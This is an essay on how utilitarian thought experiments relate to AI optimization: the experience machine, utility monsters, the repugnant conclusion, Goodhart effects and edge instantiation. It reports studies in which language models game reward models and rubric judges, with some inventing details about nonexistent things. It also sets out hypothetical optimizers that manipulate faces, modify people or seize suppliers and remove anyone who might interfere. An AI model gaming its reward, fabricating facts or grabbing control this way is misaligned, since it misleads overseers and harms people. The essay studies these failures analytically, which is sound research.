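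The user of Nozick's machine maximizes her own pleasure and can affect only her own brain, so her case is quite different from a test of utilitarianism, which counts everyone's pleasure. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article explains, a hedonistic utilitarian might well refuse to plug in, because by staying out she could persuade two other people to plug in, and two blissful lives contain more happiness than one. For the machine to pose a problem about right action, somebody must be able to plug in the whole population. Muehlhauser and Helm describe such a case when they compare a machine that maximizes human pleasure to one that connects everyone to Nozick's device.

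Most people who hear Nozick's story say they would refuse to plug in. The argument against hedonism is an inference to the best explanation, namely that people refuse because contact with reality is good for them in itself. Critics have proposed other explanations, such as status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. He told students who had never studied philosophy that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to be unplugged. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 percent of those told nothing about their real lives chose reality, compared with 13 percent of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail and 50 percent of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared about reality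 as much as Nozick supposed, one would expect nearly all of the third group to leave.

De Brigard had only 24 students in each group and never asked any of them Nozick's own question. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put that question to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 percent) chose reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted the story, for example that the machine might malfunction. Weijers then changed the story in stages, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports the effect of each change. Removing irrelevant features raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of the respondent added another 12. The last 12 points came from saying that the stranger, Boris, had already spent half his life in a machine, so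 that neither option was the status quo. In this final version, 55 percent of 77 students thought Boris should choose the machine.

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) found a flaw in this design. Boris's life in the machine is much more enjoyable than his real one, so someone could choose the machine for him and still think that reality matters, but less than that much extra pleasure. Responses to De Brigard's prisoner and millionaire cases suggest that many people think this. Rowland therefore told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose reality for him.

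The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article treats this study as badly flawed because Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. Rowland had anticipated the complaint. He asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Indifferent people would also have split roughly evenly between the two boxes. That is a fair reply, but when the two lives are equally pleasant, anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism has a reason to choose the real one. The 90 percent figure therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

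The 2018 results suggest that other people account for a large part of that weight. Weijers asked 140 American adults about a version close to Nozick's, and 42 percent said they should accept a place in the machine. He gave another 101 a version in which all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68 percent said they should accept. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still explains the reluctance to plug in by status quo bias and risk aversion, and adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in them.

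Together, the experiments weaken the claim that nearly everyone would turn down a far more pleasant life in order to keep a real one. They do much less to weaken the claim that pleasure isn't the only thing that makes a life go well, and that claim is enough to refute hedonism. Supporting it doesn't require an extreme case. Rowland compares two lives with the same amount of pleasure, and Nozick's promise of unlimited bliss is a distraction because it leads some people who value reality to accept the trade. An optimizer that ranked lives by pleasure alone would have no reason to prefer Boris's real life to the simulated one, and would presumably provide whichever took fewer resources.

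### Utility monsters

A page earlier in the same book, Nozick describes "utility monsters", who gain far more utility from any sacrifice other people make than those people lose. Utilitarianism then seems to require everyone else to give up everything they have. Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (2019) applies the idea to income: if a few people got enormous happiness from consumption, the rest of us should give them our money.

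Suppose that ten people share 100 loaves of bread. Each gets 10 units of welfare from a first loaf, 9 from a second, and so on down to 1 from a tenth. Equal shares give each person 55 units and the group 550. Now a monster arrives who gets 20 units from every loaf, however many it has already eaten. Giving it even a hungry person's only loaf takes 10 units from that person and adds 20 for the monster, so the greatest total, 2,000, comes from giving the monster all the bread. Utilitarians usually explain why sharing is good by saying that an extra loaf does less for someone who already has plenty, but that explanation doesn't apply to the monster.

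Whoever hands out the bread maximizes total welfare without needing any special power. The extreme element is the monster's capacity to benefit, which opens the case to a different objection. Derek Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives. If we can't imagine such a life, our reaction to sacrificing people for it is probably a reaction to something else, perhaps to an ordinary glutton. Parfit added that large numbers of people can produce similar results, and a larger population is easy to imagine.

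Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such beings could become real. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources a "super-beneficiary", a term they prefer because they find "monster" potentially offensive. They assume that suitably designed AI systems could be conscious, and describe several ways in which the minds of such systems might outdo ours. One is that digital minds might need less energy. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of digital life for each month of human life.

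Another is speed, since a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human and fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. At first, doubling the speed would require roughly twice the hardware, so it would produce no more experience per unit of hardware than making a second copy. But it would let a single mind keep benefiting from additional resources at almost the same rate, as Nozick's monster does with bread.

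Designers could also remove the boredom and tolerance that wear down human pleasures. More speculatively, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could create pleasures beyond the human range. An animal in a fire can lose all its future offspring in moments, while no single meal affects its reproduction as much, so natural selection would have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineered mind might have pleasures as strong as the worst torments. If well-being consists in satisfied preferences, designers could create minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Minds with superhumanly strong preferences are harder to make sense of. In standard utility theory, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a million changes none of its choices, so we can't tell from its choices alone that its preferences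 are a million times stronger than anyone else's.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for failing to distinguish a single being whose interests outweigh ours, a utility monster, from many beings whose combined interests do. The difference affects how worried a utilitarian should be. Many people who reject utilitarianism would still save a thousand strangers rather than one, and a thousand modest digital minds are much more like the strangers than like the monster. The criticism applies to easy copying but not to faster thinking or intense pleasure, which would benefit individual minds.

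Nozick thought it obviously unacceptable to sacrifice everyone to the monster, and used that judgement against utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom are less sure what the case shows. They think that ignoring the interests of super-beneficiaries could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting those interests naively could be disastrous for humanity. They also think other theories face the problem too, because even if nobody violates anyone's rights, super-beneficiaries might have stronger claims than human beings to public aid and scarce resources.

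### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit's extreme case uses the large numbers he recommended. The repugnant conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with very good lives, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives that are barely worth living.

The total view implies this because it adds up everyone's welfare. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion. Ten trillion people with a welfare of 0.2 each have a total of 2 trillion, so the second population is better on this view. More generally, a population whose members each have a low positive welfare e is better than N people with welfare w if it has more than Nw/e members. In this example, that means more than 5 trillion people at a welfare of 0.2, or more than 1,000 trillion at 0.001. Since the total view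 places no limit on the number of people, some population is always large enough. On a view that ranks populations by average welfare, the first population is better, because its average is 100 rather than 0.2.

For decades philosophers tried to construct theories that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) summarizes a series of impossibility theorems showing that every way of avoiding it has some other counterintuitive implication. One such implication is that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones.

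*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas* by 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists. The signatories include John Broome, Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Yew-Kwang Ng and Marc Fleurbaey, along with Alexander Berger of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They agree that a theory can imply the repugnant conclusion and still be adequate. Many plausible principles imply the conclusion, but the signatories don't see this as a reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They also agree that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive.

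The signatories reject only the step from "this theory implies the repugnant conclusion" to "this theory is inadequate". They don't endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they take no position on whether it is desirable for a theory to avoid the conclusion. A critic can still count the implication against the total view, but she has to compare it with the drawbacks of the alternatives. Weatherson similarly treats an intuition about a case as one consideration among several.

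They disagree about why. Some distrust the intuition, because people can't picture trillions, are bad at adding up very small benefits, and may imagine a life "barely worth living" as a bad life. Others take the impossibility theorems as an argument for the conclusion, or doubt that the idea of a life worth living is clear enough to support any verdict. According to the statement, Parfit changed his mind late in his career and decided that nobody can reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible.

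Two of the signatories, Toby Ord and Torbjörn Tännsjö, also appear in Knutsson's list of philosophers who have endorsed the world destruction argument against negative utilitarianism. This isn't necessarily inconsistent. The judgement that the ruler should not kill everybody doesn't depend on adding up trillions of tiny benefits, so someone can trust it and still distrust their reaction to Parfit's populations. They would then be judging each case by how reliable their reaction to it is, rather than by repugnance alone.

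### Agents and rankings

Parfit compares two populations and asks which is better. In his case, nobody creates the ten trillion people or sacrifices the ten billion to make room for them. Greaves and Ord emphasize that the total view is only an axiology, a ranking of states of affairs as better or worse. It doesn't specify whether anyone ought to produce the best state available, settle for a good enough one, or respect certain constraints on their actions. So a person could consistently accept the repugnant conclusion and deny that anyone may bring about the larger population.

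Smart's argument depends on its agent. His target is a principle about what people should do, and he refutes it by describing someone who follows it and has the power to do so completely. More than fifty years before Muehlhauser and Helm, his example had the essentials of the Golem Genie: an objective, an optimizer and a feasible set large enough to include the extreme. Nozick's monster and machine also involve choices, but the person choosing has modest powers, and the extreme lies in the creature that benefits or the experiences on offer. So some philosophical thought experiments already tested theories by extreme optimization, while others tested only how theories rank outcomes.

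A ranking can influence what an agent does even if she doubts it. Greaves and Ord consider someone who is unsure which axiology is correct and weights each by how probable she thinks it is. Suppose she gives the average view a probability of 99 percent and the total view 1 percent, and treats a unit on one scale as equal to a unit on the other. On the average view, Parfit's smaller population is better by 99.8 units, or about 99 after weighting. On the total view, the larger one is better by 1 trillion, or 10 billion after weighting. On this approach, she should therefore prefer the larger population, although she is nearly certain that it is worse. The result depends on the common scale, which some philosophers think is meaningless. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take the result as an objection to this way of handling uncertainty.

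Some signatories of the *Utilitas* statement point out that the repugnant conclusion assumes populations can be as large as one likes, and that in every choice anybody actually faces, theories that imply it may agree with theories that don't. If a theory must be true of all possible cases, this is no defence unless judgements about practical cases deserve more weight than judgements about impossible ones, as these signatories think they may. Digital minds also make the defence less secure, because they don't need food or houses, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that they could multiply exponentially until they reached some other limit.

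An agent who could create trillions of people and wanted the greatest total welfare might still not choose lives barely worth living. Suppose it takes 10 units of resources to keep a person alive at a welfare of zero, and 1 more for each unit of welfare above that. A life at 100 then takes 110 units, and a life at 0.2 takes 10.2. With 1.1 trillion units, the agent can support ten billion people at 100, for a total of 1 trillion, or about 108 billion people at 0.2, for a total of about 22 billion. Parfit's ten trillion people would need 102 trillion units, and the agent could use the same resources to give more than 900 billion people excellent lives, with a total over forty times as high.

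Different resource requirements would reverse the choice. If a life at welfare level 100 required 1,000 units of resources and a life at 0.2 required 1, the agent would get twice as much welfare per unit from the lives at 0.2 and would fill the world with them. Parfit's argument leaves out resource requirements because it depends only on the two welfare totals. But without knowing those requirements, we can't tell which population a powerful follower of the total view would create.

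## Goodhart effects: when a good measure fails under pressure

These agents rank populations by total welfare itself, because each example stipulates how much welfare everyone has. Governments and charities seldom know that, so they rely on a proxy, something they can measure or state that usually accompanies what they value, such as test scores for education or national income for welfare. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the popular wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

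*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The relationship may weaken, or it may reverse, so that higher scores on the proxy come with worse results. The paper describes four kinds of Goodhart effect (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), which often occur together.

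### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Suppose a foundation funds whichever charity has the highest estimated benefit, and each estimate is the true benefit plus some random error. The winner probably runs a good programme, but its estimate is probably also too high, because selecting for an inexact measure also selects for the error in it. This is the regressional effect.

Let M = V + N, where M is the measured score, V the true value and N the noise. If V and N are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, the expected value of V at a score of m is

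m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N)).

When both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, so a charity with a measured score of 6 has an expected value of 3. If the noise had a variance of 3, the expected value would be only 1.5. Manheim and Garrabrant think that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. The effect is fairly mild, though. In the first case, a charity that scores 8 has an expected value of 4, so the foundation should still pick the top scorer but expect a value below its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that with noise like this, a higher score always means a higher expected value.

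The extremal effect can be much worse. Very high scores may occur only in circumstances quite unlike those in which people learned to trust the proxy. An inspector who ranks hospital wards by how little pain patients report will usually favour the good ones, but the ward with the least reported pain may be one where every patient is unconscious. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

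In both cases somebody selects among existing options. The causal effect arises when somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher can raise grades by changing them in the register, without teaching anyone anything. Similarly, a person who judges his character by the number of promises he keeps could raise the count by making and keeping hundreds of trivial ones.

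The adversarial effect involves a second agent with different aims. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India wanted fewer cobras and offered a reward for dead ones. Some people bred cobras to kill for the reward, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

### When the error has heavy tails

How mild the regressional effect is depends on the distribution of the noise. Normally distributed noise produces huge errors so rarely that a very high score usually reflects some real value as well as some luck. If the noise has heavy tails, huge errors are much more common, and a single error can account for a very high score by itself.

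Suppose a scholarship committee considers students whose merit is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The office records merit correctly for 999 students in every 1,000, but for the remaining one a typing error adds a random amount of up to a million. If the committee requires a recorded score of at least 9, the students it selects have an average merit of about 9.5. If it raises the cutoff to 1,000, it selects only students whose scores contain typing errors. Their average merit is about 5, which is what the committee would get by choosing at random.

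Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They consider options whose score, the sum of true value and an independent error, exceeds some threshold. If the error has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than the tail of true value, the expected true value of these options approaches the average across all options as the threshold rises. If the error has a very light tail and true value has no upper limit, their expected true value grows without limit.

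El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization does nothing for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. They find the strong form when the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. The true value of the selected options then rises at first but later falls back to the average. As a rough guide, they suggest that with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting fewer than the top 49 percent of candidates can already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

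Falling back to the average only wastes the optimization, whereas a disaster requires the error to depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heavier for worse options. The highest scores then go to the worst options, and expected value falls without limit. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption more generally. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when goal and error both have light tails, and they give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which too much optimization does harm. A critic of hedonism would see the universe of tiny ecstatic minds as a case of dependent error, since in the critic's view hedonism is most mistaken about one of the worst outcomes.

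### Features that a proxy leaves out

A proxy can also be accurate about some of the things that matter and omit the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of features that a person wants more of, such as the well-being of a community. Each feature has a lowest possible level. Resources are limited, so at some point an agent can raise one feature only by lowering another. The person's true utility depends on every feature, but the proxy that the agent maximizes includes only some of them.

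They prove that if the agent's efforts converge on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. Suppose one of these features were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly, which would leave the proxy score unchanged and free some resources, then use those resources on a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

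One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the levels of these four features. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest when every feature is at 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no feature can fall below zero. The system then raises those two to about 7.07 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, for a utility of about 14.1.

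The theorem alone doesn't show that maximizing a proxy is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", and the philosopher Sven Neth gives a case where it is the best state possible. Suppose value is x + 2y and the proxy is y, where neither feature can fall below zero and x + y can be at most 5. The agent reduces x to zero and raises y to 5, which gives a value of 10, the highest feasible.

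In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Neth therefore asks what else must be true for the proxy to do harm. His main example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of them negative. Value is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, so each further unit of happiness uses twice as many resources as the one before. The best state splits the resources equally, so 2^x = 2^y = 10, both features are about 3.32, and the total value is about 6.64.

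Suppose that nobody can measure beauty and the agent maximizes x alone. It reduces y to zero, which leaves 2^x = 19, so x and the total are both about 4.25. This is a small gain if the world started at (2, 2), worth 4, but a substantial loss if it started at (3, 3), worth 6.

Starting from (3, 3), the total can rise before it falls. That state uses only 16 of the 20 units of resources, so the agent can first raise happiness to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, which brings the total to 6.58. After that, it has to give up beauty to gain more happiness. At (4, 2) the total is back to 6, and at (4.17, 1) it is 5.17. Someone who checked the results during the initial rise would have concluded that the proxy was working well.

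### Compactness and the two balance conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm is Compactness. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that the available resources allow is closed and bounded, ignoring the minimum levels of the features. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that the resources don't allow or that is worse than the chosen level. They prove that Compactness holds exactly when maximizing any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any given level, provided that some feature the proxy omits has a low enough minimum. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10, the agent would end up with x at about 4.32 and a total of about −5.68.

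Neth thinks Compactness is too weak in one way, because the harm depends on how far the unmentioned features can fall, and that may not be very far. His example satisfies Compactness, yet the world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because beauty can't fall below zero.

He also thinks it is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order, so (3.32, 3.32) is still the best feasible state and the proxy still leads to (4.25, 0). But Compactness now fails, even though a proxy can surely do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

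He proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum in every feasible state where true utility is highest. When it holds, maximizing the proxy can't lead to a best state, because doing so drives all the unmentioned features to their minimum. Minimal Balance holds in the example because the best state contains beauty.

Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. A world that starts at (3, 3) satisfies the condition, because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. A world that starts at (2, 2) doesn't, because 4.25 is more than 4. Both conditions require less of a theory of value than Compactness does. For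 Actual Balance, the theory only has to rank states from better to worse, and for Minimal Balance it only has to identify the best ones.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible where the unmentioned features contribute a lot to value, as the significance of papers does in a department that counts publications. He stresses that his results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm would come. (He also considers remedies, such as stopping when things start to get worse.)

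A more serious difficulty is that Actual Balance can fail as the agent becomes more powerful. Suppose the agent in Neth's example has 100 units of resources instead of 20. Maximizing happiness alone now gives 2^x = 99, so x is about 6.63. The best state is now worth about 11.29, so the shortfall has grown from 2.4 to nearly 4.7. But a world that started at (3, 3) now ends up better off than it began, instead of worse off, even though it has lost all its beauty.

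This happens because happiness can make up for missing beauty when value is their sum. If value were happiness multiplied by beauty, a world without beauty would be worth nothing, however happy it was. So whether a powerful agent with an incomplete proxy would ruin the world depends on how far one good can replace another, which is a question for moral philosophers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use different assumptions to argue that a fixed objective about outcomes tends to be catastrophic once an agent is capable enough.

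### Measurements in language models

Gao and colleagues measured a Goodhart effect in 2022. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model's ratings instead and called them the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on those ratings to serve as proxies. Then they optimized against the proxies, either by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score or by using reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher.

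With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell. When Gao and colleagues picked the best of many answers, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Normally distributed noise can't produce such a fall, so they attribute it mostly to the extremal effect. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

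More data helps, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the law held exactly, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons.

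Many developers now have one language model grade another's answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "uses clear language". In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics, using a weaker judge to grade its answers. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 percent between steps 400 and 600, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 percent. The drop was much larger on science questions, where the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 percent.

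A judge that was too generous by a fixed amount could not have caused this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gets every number wrong but still ranks all the answers correctly, so selecting the highest score does no harm. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge is also a language model and could be wrong in ways that change during training, but they have other evidence that the trained model had learned to exploit the rubric. When they randomly left out about half of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raised the score, the fall on science questions shrank to 16.4 points.

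Under optimization, the true ("gold") score sometimes levels off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that this happened while the proxy score kept rising, and that between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy score did not reflect real quality. One of their proxies rewarded confident, specific answers without checking facts. Models trained against it learned to make up details about things that don't exist, and did so in at least 97 percent of the tests.

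### Is a moral theory a proxy?

In each of these experiments, the proxy was meant to track a gold score. A hedonist, however, claims that pleasure is what is good, not a convenient substitute for it. Neth's model allows for this because, as he notes, the true utility function can represent many ethical frameworks, including ones that give weight to fairness and justice. People use a proxy because they can't write that function down.

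A Goodhart effect needs a gap between the measure and the target, and this creates a dilemma for anyone who uses Goodhart effects against a moral theory:

- (1) Either the theory ranks all possible outcomes correctly, or it ranks some of them wrongly.
- (2) If it ranks them all correctly, the feasible outcome it ranks highest really is the best, however strange it looks.
- (3) If it ranks some of them wrongly, there is already a possible case that counts against it, whether or not anyone ever optimizes anything.
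- (4) So a Goodhart effect can't reveal a fault in the theory that a counterexample couldn't.

Neth's example illustrates both possibilities. A hedonist thinks that (4.25, 0) is the best feasible state. The theorem about unmentioned features doesn't trouble her, because she denies that beauty matters in itself. A pluralist, who also values beauty, thinks the hedonist is wrong to rank (4.25, 0) above (3, 3). But the pluralist can already present that comparison as an ordinary counterexample. The hedonist will presumably accept the implication, and they will then argue about whether beauty matters in itself, which no result about optimization can settle.

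Premise (2) is true of the ranking, but an agent also has to work out where each option belongs in it. Even if hedonism is true, a hedonist has to estimate how much pleasure each option would produce, and if she picks the option with the highest estimate, she will get a regressional effect, as the foundation did with its charities. A programmer who replaces "pleasure" in the theory with "reward signal" has also created a proxy for hedonism. In both cases the error is in applying the theory, so a bad result is not evidence against the theory.

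One complication for premise (3) is that people may have no considered judgement about a universe of very alien minds, or may have a mistaken one. The theory could then be wrong about that universe without anyone being able to show it, and an agent that maximized the theory's ranking might still create the universe. This makes relying on a false theory more dangerous, though the theory would be false even if no agent acted on it.

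For someone who hasn't decided whether to believe a moral theory, the theory can still be a proxy in one sense. People usually come to trust a moral theory because it gives sensible verdicts in familiar cases. Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, observes that moral systems which agree about common situations diverge dramatically about extreme ones. If so, familiar cases support several theories about equally, and we can't use them to determine which is right at the extremes. Anyone who chose hedonism on that evidence would be like the inspector who trusts reports of pain because they worked well in ordinary wards. The obvious remedy is to examine extreme cases before relying on the theory, as Smart did with his world-exploder.

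Some moral principles are proxies even according to their defenders. Hare, for example, defends the principle of keeping promises on the ground that most of us rarely meet the cases where it goes wrong. That defence doesn't extend to an agent that tries to keep as many promises as possible, because such an agent has a reason to create unusual cases, for example by making hundreds of promises that nobody wanted.

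## Edge instantiation: when the highest score goes to a strange case

Hundreds of trivial promises are still promises, but nobody who praises promise-keeping has them in mind. In *Edge instantiation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that optimization tends to produce cases like this. Suppose people want an outcome X and give an agent an objective that seems to score X highly. The highest-scoring outcome may then lie at an extreme edge of the options, where it is a very unnatural instance of X or not an X at all. Yudkowsky offers this as a hypothesis about most objectives that people might write down or teach to a machine, and he expects the problem to remain after most simple fixes.

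He states two premises. The first is the orthogonality thesis, roughly that a highly capable agent can have almost any goal, so a powerful optimizer won't pursue what its designers meant unless somebody builds it to. The second is that human values are complex. If they were very simple, people could write them down in full, and the highest-scoring outcome would be what people wanted, however extreme.

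### Hibbard's smiling faces

Yudkowsky's main example is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to have simple machines learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then build what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky replied that a machine with those values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

A human face is about 20 centimetres tall. A smiley 20 nanometres tall is ten million times smaller in each dimension, so the material in one face would make about 10^21 of them. If the machine's objective is to make as many smiles as possible, regardless of size, it should make each one as small as it can while it still counts as a smile.

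Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about this for years. In 2003 Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy Hibbard's measure of happiness. Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that he had no wish to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. This example counts against him. He rejects the recording because he values his wife and not only the sound, and a machine that valued only the sound would have no such reason to reject it. Hibbard also expected any truly intelligent AI to develop richer values from simple ones, as babies do, but the orthogonality thesis gives us reason to doubt this.

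Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky (2006) replied that people call an outcome stupid when it is far from their own goals. Because the machine is its code, it doesn't review its instructions and reject them if they look wrong.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky separates telling two things apart from classifying them. Any machine can tell a photograph of a smile from a molecular smiley face, but examples collected before molecular smiley faces existed don't settle whether one counts as a smile. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although her smile is only paint.

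This argument about learning is weaker now than when Yudkowsky made it, since current AI models can easily work out that Hibbard wanted happy people. But in another argument, Yudkowsky supposes that the machine classifies every facial expression exactly as Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it wires a face into a permanent smile and makes copies. Its perfect understanding of "smile" doesn't prevent this, because its objective is still the number of smiles.

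Hibbard (2012) conceded an error in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, though not the one Yudkowsky had emphasized most. By then he had changed the goal to people's long-term life satisfaction, and he realized that an AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but called it moot. His concession is close to the other half of Yudkowsky's 2003 objection, that a euphoric drug would also satisfy the measure.

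### Variables that nobody mentioned

The size of the smiles illustrates a general point that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. Yudkowsky's examples are a universe with as many paperclips as possible and no humans, and a machine that makes people as safe as possible by taking away all their freedom.

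The word "often" matters because an omitted variable goes to an extreme only if changing it improves something the objective includes. Suppose a delivery company tells a program to minimize journey times but leaves out fuel use. The vans will go as fast as they can, because each extra mile per hour saves time and fuel use isn't part of the objective. The company also left out the colour of the vans, but that stays the same because repainting them saves no time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem meets this condition because all the features compete for the same resources.

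The post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises a further doubt. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible gains enormously from taking over the world, but one that wants exactly 15 could apparently just run an efficient factory. The post's answer is that output varies by chance. If the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, its expected score is

−Var(v) − (E(v) − 15)².

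A factory that averages 15 widgets with a variance of 4 has an expected score of −4. If the AI seized control of its suppliers and removed anyone who might interfere, it might reduce the variance to 0.01 and raise its score to −0.01. The factory would still make an ordinary number of widgets, but with extremely low variance. The improvement is tiny by human standards, but the objective gives the AI no reason to pass it up.

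### Ambiguity, bad wishes and coding errors

Yudkowsky's claim about edge instantiation concerns which result scores highest, so it is much stronger than the claim that some reading of an instruction is bad. Edge instantiation is easy to confuse with ambiguity, where an instruction permits many results and the machine may produce one its author didn't have in mind. Suppose a machine can make a million kinds of object that count as smiles, and ten of them are microscopic. If it picked a kind at random, the chance of a microscopic one would be 1 in 100,000. If it ranks the kinds by how many of each it can make, it will pick a microscopic one every time.

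Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" is broader. In another essay for the IEET, Danaher describes it as a superintelligence achieving a benign-looking final goal in a way that seems perverse to us. The reading guide *Superintelligence 12* summarizes one example, in which people ask an AI to make them smile and it manipulates their facial muscles. The AI knows what they meant, but its goal is to produce smiles.

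Yudkowsky classifies edge instantiation as a special case of perverse instantiation. A wish can also go wrong in an ordinary case. Russell compares his observation to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The wish goes wrong at his next meal, when he picks up a piece of bread. Touching food is a very ordinary kind of touching, and nobody has searched for the strangest way to grant the wish.

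Edge instantiation also differs from a coding error. If a programmer types a minus sign by mistake and the machine minimizes smiles, a careful colleague could find the mistake by comparing the program with its specification, but the machine that makes molecular smileys may match its specification exactly.

### The universe of blissful minds

A galaxy of molecular smileys scores very well on the stated objective but contains none of the happiness Hibbard wanted, so he misstated his aim. An aim is itself mistaken if the outcome is exactly what its author wanted and is still bad. Critics accuse hedonistic utilitarians of having a mistaken aim when they describe a universe of tiny minds in bliss.

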